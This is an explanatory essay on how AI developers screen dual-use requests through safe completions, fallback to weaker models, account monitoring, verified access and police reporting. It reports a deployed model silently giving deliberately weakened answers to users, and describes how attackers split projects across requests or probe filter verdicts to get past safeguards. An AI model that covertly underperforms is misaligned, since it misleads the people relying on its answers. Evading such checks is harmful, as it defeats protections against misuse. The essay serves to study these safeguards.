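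Human reviewers' ratings mostly matched the automatic grader's. The reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. In the controlled comparison, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% for the refusal model. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal model's 30%. This makes it less likely that the gains merely reflect a bias in the grader towards OpenAI's view of a good answer.

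### Where limited answers fail

The reward grades one reply at a time. If a user splits a harmful project into five harmless questions, all five answers can get perfect safety scores, so the training doesn't teach the chatbot to object. A limited answer may also help by showing the user what to ask next. Detecting this requires a check that compares requests. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), attacks spread over many requests were another reason for the company's rule on keeping traffic for 30 days.

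OpenAI's method teaches the chatbot to stay general when a topic is restricted. In later tests in OpenSafeIntent, however, single answers that stayed general on dual-use requests were unsafe much more often than answers that helped with a safer version of the task. Part of that difference may reflect disagreement about what counts as harmful, since OpenAI's policy permits overviews that another grader could mark as harmful. Even so, a developer would probably do better to reward the chatbot for helping with a safer task than for answering the original question vaguely.

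The amount of help also depended on the wording. Uppaal and colleagues scored answers on a scale from 0 to 1. Claude Sonnet 4.6's best and worst answers to five wordings of the same request differed by 0.32 on average, and by 0.23 among safe answers alone. Two honest people with the same problem could therefore get different amounts of help. GPT-5.4's safe answers differed by only 0.08, but the difference across all its answers was 0.27, mostly because rewording a request could turn a safe answer into an unsafe one.

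Safe completion was much rarer in *DUAL-Bench* (2025), which tested models that read images as well as text. The GPT-5 family did best, with an average rate of 7.9%. GPT-5-Nano, the smallest of them, reached 12.9% but was the least stable when the researchers altered the inputs. These were the first GPT-5 models, and newer ones may do better. Still, the results suggest that a habit learned mainly from text may not carry over to images.

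### Fallback to a weaker model

With a limited answer, the capable model has to hold back the dangerous part. Fallback avoids relying on its restraint by giving the request to a model that is worse at the dangerous task. Anthropic uses this for several Claude models, and the choice of the weaker model depends on the subject:

| Model the user chose | Kind of request flagged | What answers instead |
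|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 or 5.1 | Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 |
| Fable 5 or 5.1 | Dual-use biology and chemistry | Opus 5 |
| Opus 5 or 5.5 | Higher-risk offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 |
| Opus 5.5 | Dual-use biology | Opus 5 |
| Opus 5 or 5.5 | Attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning | Nothing, because the service blocks the request |

Opus 5 answers biology questions itself. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that Opus 5 is less capable than Fable 5 at the long research tasks that could lead to significant risk.

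In the Claude apps, the user sees a notice that the model has switched and a label showing which model wrote the answer. The conversation stays with the weaker model until the user switches back. The filter may then flag the conversation again because the original request is still in it, so Anthropic suggests editing the earlier message. The user can also turn off automatic switching, and a flagged request will then pause the conversation. Anthropic's programming interface for businesses blocks a flagged request and returns a reason instead of an answer, unless the business has set up a fallback. The weaker model has its own safeguards and may also refuse.

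The cost rule for setting a threshold can show what fallback changes. Suppose a refusal costs a legitimate user 1 unit and a full answer to a harmful request does 10,000 units of harm on average. The other two costs are also invented:

| Response | Cost if the request is legitimate | Cost if it is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer from the strong model | 0 | 10,000 |
| Answer from the weaker model | 0.1 | 10 |
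| Refusal | 1 | 0 |

If the developer can only answer or refuse, she should refuse whenever the probability of harm is above about 0.01%. With fallback, the cheapest choice is:

- a full answer below about 0.001%
- fallback between about 0.001% and 8%
- refusal above about 8%

Fallback therefore reduces the harm from both kinds of error. Legitimate users whose requests score between 0.01% and 8% get a slightly worse answer instead of none. Because a wrong flag does little harm, the developer can also lower the flagging threshold to a tenth of its old value, which stops the strong model from answering some harmful requests it would otherwise have answered. Fallback does not help with harmful requests that score below 0.001%, which still get the strong model's full answer.

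All of this requires a weaker model that is nearly as good at ordinary work and much worse at the dangerous kind. If both models could do 10,000 units of harm, sending the request to the weaker one would achieve nothing. Anthropic reports results that fit the requirement fairly well. Mythos 5, the less restricted version of Fable 5, is far ahead of Opus 4.8 at developing exploits. On the command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, the gap was much smaller:

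| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 88.0% |
| Fable 5, with 20.9% of attempts falling back to Opus 4.8 | 84.3% |
| Opus 4.8 | 82.7% |

Fallback lowered Fable 5's score by about four points. If the service had refused the flagged attempts instead, and they had counted as failures, Fable 5 would have scored about 70%, assuming it did as well as Mythos 5 on the rest. This estimate is rough because the flagged attempts may have been easier or harder than the others, but it supports Anthropic's claim that a fallback is far better for the user than a refusal.

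### The dispute over hidden safeguards

An attacker who sees a fallback knows that the filter flagged his message, so he can change it and try again. Anthropic initially tried to avoid this for requests about building frontier language models. When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, it gave deliberately weakened answers to these requests without notifying the user, while the service openly redirected flagged requests about cybersecurity and biology.

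Anthropic disclosed this in the model's 319-page system card. According to the passage quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, the methods included modifying the prompt and using steering vectors, which shift a model's behaviour by changing its internal activations.

*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it appalling to lose access to a leading model "in an under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said the "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that companies use AI safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Anthropic apologised and announced that these requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, like the others.

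*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) gives the company's explanation for using a hidden safeguard. People can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden safeguard can cover a narrower range of requests and produce very few false positives, which let Anthropic release the model sooner.

Xin and colleagues' experiment supports the first part of this, because their attacking program succeeded far more often when it could use the filter's verdicts. A hidden filter also needs a smaller safety margin if attackers can't tell where its boundary lies. Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers, so the change may have caused some honest users to be wrongly flagged.

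But a hidden safeguard does more harm than a refusal to each person it wrongly flags. A researcher who gets a refusal can use another tool. If she gets deliberately poor code, she may spend a week on it and conclude that her idea doesn't work, which could harm her far more than the 1 unit assigned to a refusal. She also can't report the mistake, so the developer loses one way to find false positives. Anthropic expected the measure to affect very little traffic, but anyone who got a bad answer about training a model had reason to wonder whether it was deliberate.

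The secrecy may not have lasted against its intended targets, either. A rival laboratory could test Fable 5 on tasks with known answers and compare its results with another model's. An ordinary user is much less likely to do this.

The critics had the better case. A developer can hide what triggered a flag from attackers while still telling users that the answer is limited, and a visible fallback does roughly this. Silent monitoring, such as Claude's self-assessment, is also easier to defend than silent weakening, because the user still gets the model's normal answer. Making the safeguard visible did not settle every objection. Willison wanted Anthropic to drop this category of restriction, and Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that the company could still use its best model for work that it blocked others from doing.

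### Ending the conversation

In August 2025, Anthropic gave two of its models the ability to end a chat in its consumer apps. It did this mainly in case the models have welfare that abusive conversations could harm, according to *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025). Anthropic told the models to end a chat only if the user asks or several attempts to redirect the conversation have failed. It also told them not to end one when someone may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others, since that person may need the conversation most.

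Ending the chat is a weak filter because the user can immediately open a new one, or edit an earlier message and continue from there. A new chat removes any false story or gradual escalation that had built up, but editing a late message keeps most of it. Ending the chat also makes little sense when the filter is unsure about a single request, because the reason for doing it is the user's persistence.

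### Choosing a response to one request

Suppose a man asks how to get into his mother's email account. He writes that she has dementia, that nobody knows her password and that her bills arrive there. Yuan and colleagues give regaining access to an account as an example of a dual-use request, because the same methods can open somebody else's account. Now imagine 1,000 people send this message. 990 are telling the truth, and 10 want to get into an account they have no right to use.

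Refusing would deny help to all 990 families. Asking whether the mother agrees would achieve little, because the 10 impostors would say yes. Falling back to an older model is no better, since it can probably explain account recovery about as well as a new one. Nothing in the message justifies ending the conversation.

A limited answer works better here. The chatbot can explain the email provider's recovery process and how relatives obtain legal authority to act for someone, without describing any way around the provider's identity checks. This is safer and still gives concrete help. Impostors get the same answer, but the provider's checks should stop most of them. The chatbot can then ask which provider it is and whether the mother can still give consent, because the right procedure depends on both.

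Suppose the official process works for 900 of the 990 families. A full answer, including ways around the checks, would help the other 90 but also the 10 impostors. The limited answer is therefore better if one break-in does more than nine times as much harm as leaving one family locked out. It probably does, because someone who controls an email account can often reset the passwords to other accounts, including bank accounts.

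If the man comes back, says the provider turned him down, and asks how to avoid its checks, the chatbot should refuse that part and explain why. He may well belong to one of the 90 families. He can show a court order to the provider, but he can't prove in the chat that he has one.

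## Using evidence from accounts, identity and human review

A developer may know things about the man locked out of his mother's email that are not in the conversation, such as the other requests made from his account, where he connects from and whether anyone has verified his name. This evidence can distinguish between people who write the same words. But collecting it reduces users' privacy, and many honest people have no such evidence to offer.

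### How far one signal moves the odds

Bayes' rule gives the effect of a new piece of evidence. In its odds form:

odds after = odds before × (share of malicious users with the signal ÷ share of legitimate users with it)

Suppose a service has 100 malicious users and 1,000,000 legitimate ones, so the odds that any one user is malicious are 1 to 10,000. Half of the malicious users connect through a service that hides their location, and so do 1% of the legitimate ones. The signal is 50 times as common among malicious users, so for someone who shows it the odds are

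1/10,000 × 50 = 1/200

Counting heads gives the same answer, because 50 malicious users and 10,000 legitimate ones hide their location.

A reviewer who reads only these accounts will find about one malicious user in every 200, instead of one in every 10,000. That rate may well justify reading the accounts, but it can't justify accusing a user, because the accusation would be wrong 200 times out of 201. Under the invented costs in the previous section, a 0.5% chance of harm would be enough to send a request to a weaker model but not to refuse it.

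Each further signal multiplies the odds again, but only if the signals are independent within each group. A businessman who travels constantly may hide his location, log in from a new city every week and pay with a foreign card. If each signal is 50 times as common among malicious users, a developer who multiplied all three would put the odds that he is malicious at more than 12 to 1, even though she has learned only that he travels.

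### Patterns across requests

An account's other messages are often the most useful evidence. In its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic describes a Chinese studio whose dating apps used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people. In two weeks, at least 25,000 real users talked with these characters, having been told by the studio that every match was human. The studio's instructions read like ordinary role-play, and no single exchange revealed the deception. In another case, a procurement manager in Moscow asked for price quotes, tender documents and supplier searches. Each request was ordinary, but together they formed a plan to get around European export controls.

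Many weak signals can together provide strong evidence. If each of ten requests is twice as common among malicious users as among others, and the requests are independent, the odds that the user is malicious rise by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Odds of 1 to 10,000 would become about 1 to 10. But requests from one person are rarely independent. A virologist who asks one question about viruses will probably ask nine more, and those nine reveal little except that she is a virologist. The developer has to compare her whole history with those of other virologists, and may not have many to use.

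She also has to keep the conversations long enough to compare them, which is why Fable 5 came with a 30-day storage rule. The rule made no difference to people on consumer plans, whose chats Anthropic already kept, but it affected organisations with zero data retention, where the provider discards prompts and responses after handling them. Many regulated businesses found it hard to use a model that stored their data, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*.

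Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) is Anthropic's compromise. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, describes the public beta that opened in November 2026. The system works in these steps:

1. The customer stores its prompts and responses in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Rachel Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, reports that it must keep them for 30 days.
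2. Monitoring software scans the stored conversations from time to time, for about 15 minutes. It looks for patterns such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for signs that someone has stolen a customer's login.
3. If the software finds something, it creates a Safety Case. According to Abdullahi, in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, this contains details such as the category of harm, the status of the case and the reference numbers of the flagged transcripts.
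4. The customer's security team reads those transcripts, decides what to do and reports back to Anthropic.

| | Conversations | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's authorised staff | Can read them | Receive them in full |
| Monitoring software | Reads them | Creates them |
| Anthropic's staff | Cannot read them | Receive metadata only |

Staff at the cloud provider can't read the conversations either, although on some platforms the provider runs the monitoring.

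Having customers review their own alerts protects privacy, since no stranger reads a client's legal papers because a classifier wrongly flagged them. It works best when the customer is the victim, for instance when a thief uses its login or an AI agent exceeds its instructions. It works much less well when the customer is the culprit, because the people who review the alerts may be the people who caused them. Anthropic would see repeated alerts in the same category of harm but would have to take the customer's word for what was in the transcripts.

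Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) raises two practical problems. Customers have to staff the alert queue themselves, and when Anthropic announced the system in September, it did not say how long a period the monitoring covers. The length matters because an attacker can space out requests. If conversations are kept for only 30 days, a project that takes one careful step every six weeks may never appear as a pattern.

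OpenAI has been testing a similar system called Private Safety Processing, which sends the company a narrow safety signal without the prompts or responses behind it (Axios, *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, 2026). Both companies have accepted that software must analyze conversations together, and that large customers can refuse to let the provider's staff read them. Someone with a personal subscription has no such bargaining power, and the company keeps their chats.

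### The chikungunya grant application

In May 2026 Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants proposed to find mutations that enhance the chikungunya virus, build them into infectious copies and select the most harmful variants in live animals. Chikungunya is a mosquito-borne disease that can cause severe pain for weeks. This kind of work, called gain-of-function research, can help scientists develop vaccines and treatments, but it can also produce a more dangerous virus.

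Anthropic was also concerned that the researchers, who appeared to be civilians, planned to do the work at a military research institute. This context led Anthropic to investigate further, but it didn't change what the user received, because the classifier had already blocked every exchange about the application.

The investigation led to a platform that served dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists, in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. The platform disguised where its traffic came from and used a zero-retention service to hide what its users wrote. Its developer had also built a fallback that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts and informed governments and the other AI companies affected. The operator returned within days and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions under new identities. The chikungunya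 research also continued, and Claude helped edit its results.

The scientists kept using Claude through partner companies that had zero retention. EFS might not have changed much, because such a partner would hold the transcripts and review the alerts about its own customers.

Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A rule that treated affiliation alone as a sign of weapons work would have been wrong about most of them. The link to the military institute counted because the request was already dangerous on its face. Even with both pieces of evidence, Anthropic did not know whether anyone meant to turn the research into a weapon, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. CBS News' *Anthropic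 says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that the company does not claim that the scientists in its five biology cases intended harm.

Anthropic could still defend closing the accounts, because it had better evidence that the platform was evading its regional restrictions than that anyone was planning a weapon. In two cases about toxins and venoms, it gave the regional violation as the reason for the ban. When a scientific request is ambiguous, a developer can usually defend its decision more easily if it enforces a rule it can prove was broken. This approach doesn't help when a researcher in a permitted country pays with her own card and asks the same question.

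### Verified identity and the people it leaves out

Anthropic's classifier mostly let the toxin and venom research through, as Anthropic had designed it to. The company concluded from cases like these that it should offer its strongest biology capabilities only to trusted users. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the resulting arrangement, in which life scientists apply through the Life Sciences Verification Program and vetted organisations get a model with fewer restrictions than its public counterpart, Fable 5.2. The programme was still invitation-only in early September, according to the vendor IntuitionLabs.

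OpenAI runs several schemes. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks an organisation for:

- a verifiable identity and affiliation, and proof that the applicant may act for the organisation
- a biology research purpose that fits the institution's mission
- channels for reporting misconduct, basic controls against insiders, and a named person who watches for insider threats
- notice within 24 hours of any suspected misuse or unauthorised access

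The organisation must also tell OpenAI about material changes to its answers, and OpenAI can suspend access at its own discretion. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is narrower, covering select institutions that already have a service agreement. They get more detailed answers to dual-use questions, but OpenAI still blocks anything associated with weaponisation and monitors for abuse. In describing the program, OpenAI admits that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims.

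A retired virologist could not meet these conditions, and neither could a doctoral student whose university has not applied. A two-person start-up might have trouble assigning one employee to monitor the other. The restriction can be substantial for these people, since the August update to Fable 5 left virology and toxicology restricted.

Being unable to get verified does not make someone suspicious. Suppose 60% of legitimate researchers but only 1% of malicious users could pass a check, and the odds that a user is malicious start at 1 to 10,000. Being unable to pass would raise those odds only to about 1 to 4,000.

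| Result of the check | Legitimate researchers | Malicious users | Odds that the user is malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | 60% | 1% | 1 to 600,000 |
| Does not pass | 40% | 99% | About 1 to 4,000 |

Passing is strong evidence of good faith, but failing to pass is only weak evidence against someone, since almost everyone in the bottom row is honest too. That row includes four in ten honest researchers, who lose access because they lack a document. A developer may decide that the danger is great enough to justify excluding them, but she should describe the policy as a precaution and keep looking for other ways to admit them.

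One option is to let verified researchers vouch for others. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* describes a separate subscription plan whose applicants must be principal investigators, or the equivalent, at an academic or nonprofit institution. Once verified, an applicant can add the other researchers in the laboratory. Using the same arrangement for restricted biology would help the doctoral student but not the retired virologist.

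Verifying a user's identity also does not establish what their work is for. The people in Anthropic's biology cases were working scientists, and some could presumably have proved their names and jobs. An institution can vouch for a scientist it has misled about her own project. Anthropic gives the example of the Soviet Biopreparat programme, which employed thousands of researchers on biological weapons. Most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive research, so they would have answered questions about their purpose honestly but wrongly. A trusted-access scheme therefore has to judge the institution as well as the applicant, and OpenAI's continued monitoring of approved users makes sense for the same reason.

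### Stolen and shared accounts

Evidence about an account may not apply to the person using it. Anthropic found that criminals associated with the extortion group ShinyHunters had stolen companies' access keys to AI services and used one of them for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. Relaxing a filter for trusted customers, such as those with long clean histories, makes their keys more valuable to thieves, who can choose which accounts to target.

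Monitoring can catch some misuse of stolen keys. If an accounting firm's key suddenly sends requests at three in the morning about breaking into a retailer, something has probably gone wrong. But a thief who imitates the firm's normal use will be harder to notice, and a new employee with unusual habits may look like a thief. OpenAI's 24-hour rule helps only once the customer suspects a problem.

Account sharing causes a different error. One account in Anthropic's report was a relay that a reseller used to serve more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One customer spent about an hour on a complete grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox. A monitor that treated the account as one person would attribute that application to a user with many unrelated interests. It might also combine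 harmless questions from two customers and wrongly infer a harmful plan.

Households share logins too. If a nurse asks about overdoses for her work and her son later uses the same account to ask about the drugs in the medicine cabinet, the pattern is alarming, but she has done nothing wrong. It may justify offering the son help, but it is a poor reason to close her account.

### What human reviewers can establish

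Reviewers can follow up a flag from account monitoring or the chatbot's self-assessment by reading earlier conversations, looking up an institution or consulting a specialist. In July 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported on ChatGPT users who had asked about poisons and biological weapons and had sometimes received overly detailed answers. According to a summary by the Ukrainian news agency RBC-Ukraine, scientists and experts on biological terrorism examined the conversations, and OpenAI banned all of these users. OpenAI said that the requests were real attempts to obtain harmful information and did not come from its internal tests.

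Experts are the right people to judge how dangerous an answer is, but their training helps less in judging why somebody asked. Even after the company rules out its own testers, the person could be an independent researcher, a novelist or someone who was curious. A ban may still be reasonable if the rules forbid the request whatever its purpose. In that case the company has enforced a rule about what people may ask, and it shouldn't count every ban as a prevented poisoning.

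Human review reduces privacy in proportion to the number of false positives. At odds of 1 to 200, reviewers read the private conversations of 200 innocent people for each malicious user. Labellers who prepare training data also read private conversations, but they have no reason to find out whose they are. A company can reduce the intrusion by first showing reviewers only the flagged passages, then opening the rest of the account only if those passages justify it.

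### When to tell the police

A mistaken report to the police can do far more harm than a mistaken refusal. Police reporting became an urgent issue in Canada after a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. CityNews' *Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review* (2026) recounts that OpenAI was criticized for not reporting the shooter's ChatGPT activity to the police beforehand. Evan Solomon, the federal minister for AI, told the company to strengthen its safeguards. OpenAI was also asked to review cases it had already flagged and make sure it had properly reported them to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, said the company would join the province in calling for a national reporting standard.

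Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, warned that the changes would lead OpenAI to flag more users wrongly. He pointed to parents who were automatically reported for child abuse images after photographing a child in the bath, and to innocent people who struggled to get off no-fly lists. He said any system has to set a threshold between someone who is role-playing, someone who is describing a fantasy and someone who may be serious.

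A reviewer can usually find out more before deciding whether to report a user whose odds of attacking are 1 to 200. The cost rule leaves out this option because it compares only two choices. It might seem to favour reporting everyone at these odds, since a mass shooting is far more than 200 times as bad as an unnecessary visit from the police, but it also assumes that a report would prevent the attack. If the user has named a target and described a weapon he owns, and such details are 100 times as common among people who go on to attack as among those who don't, the odds rise to 1 to 2 and a report is easy to defend. If he has named a school and tomorrow's date, the reviewer should call the police without waiting for better evidence.

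The company doesn't have to be certain before it reports a user, because the police can check things it can't, such as whether the user has a gun. But the police can properly check only a limited number of people. If 200 of every 201 reports are false alarms, officers will learn to assume the next one is too. A teenager who expects a chatbot to call the police may also stop telling it about violent or suicidal thoughts, and then it won't refer him to a crisis line.

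Reviewing old flags after a shooting is difficult because the shooter's messages now look like an obvious warning, and reviewers who have just read them will see the same warning in other people's chats. To learn how well such messages predict violence, reviewers would have to find everyone who wrote something similar and count how many of them hurt nobody.

Leyton-Brown argued that a company which wants to detect dangerous users needs a separate system, because a psychiatrist forms an opinion of a patient while they talk and a chatbot only carries on the conversation. He also thought society should regulate this rather than leave it to private companies. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, had a similar worry about the biology cases. He told Mint that companies were making value judgements for society "without any kind of democratic or deliberative oversight". A legal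 standard for reporting would partly address this concern. It would also protect a company that followed the standard and decided not to report someone. Without that protection, the company's safest course is to report too many people.

### Missing error rates

Anyone writing such a standard will need to know how often account flags are wrong, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published this. Diario TI's *Anthropic lanza EFS* noted after the September announcement that how well the system detects abuse and reduces false positives had yet to be evaluated.

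Relative figures don't give the actual rate of false positives. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity than before, which could be a fall from 10% to 4% or from 0.1% to 0.04%. Part of the reduction came from a change of policy, because Anthropic now lets the model look for software vulnerabilities. The figure is also for the filter that blocks requests, whereas a customer deciding how many people to hire for the EFS alert queue would need the false-positive rate for alerts. If the monitoring wrongly flags one in 1,000 of a bank's 100,000 daily sessions, the bank's staff will have 100 cases to clear every day, compared with one if the rate is one in 100,000.

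Companies could publish the share of account bans that they reverse on appeal, and the share of police referrals that the police consider credible. Under EFS, customers report back on each Safety Case, so Anthropic could also count how many they confirm. Some customers would have an incentive to call their own misuse a false alarm. The count would also leave out any misuse the monitoring missed, and only the customers could read unflagged conversations to look for it.
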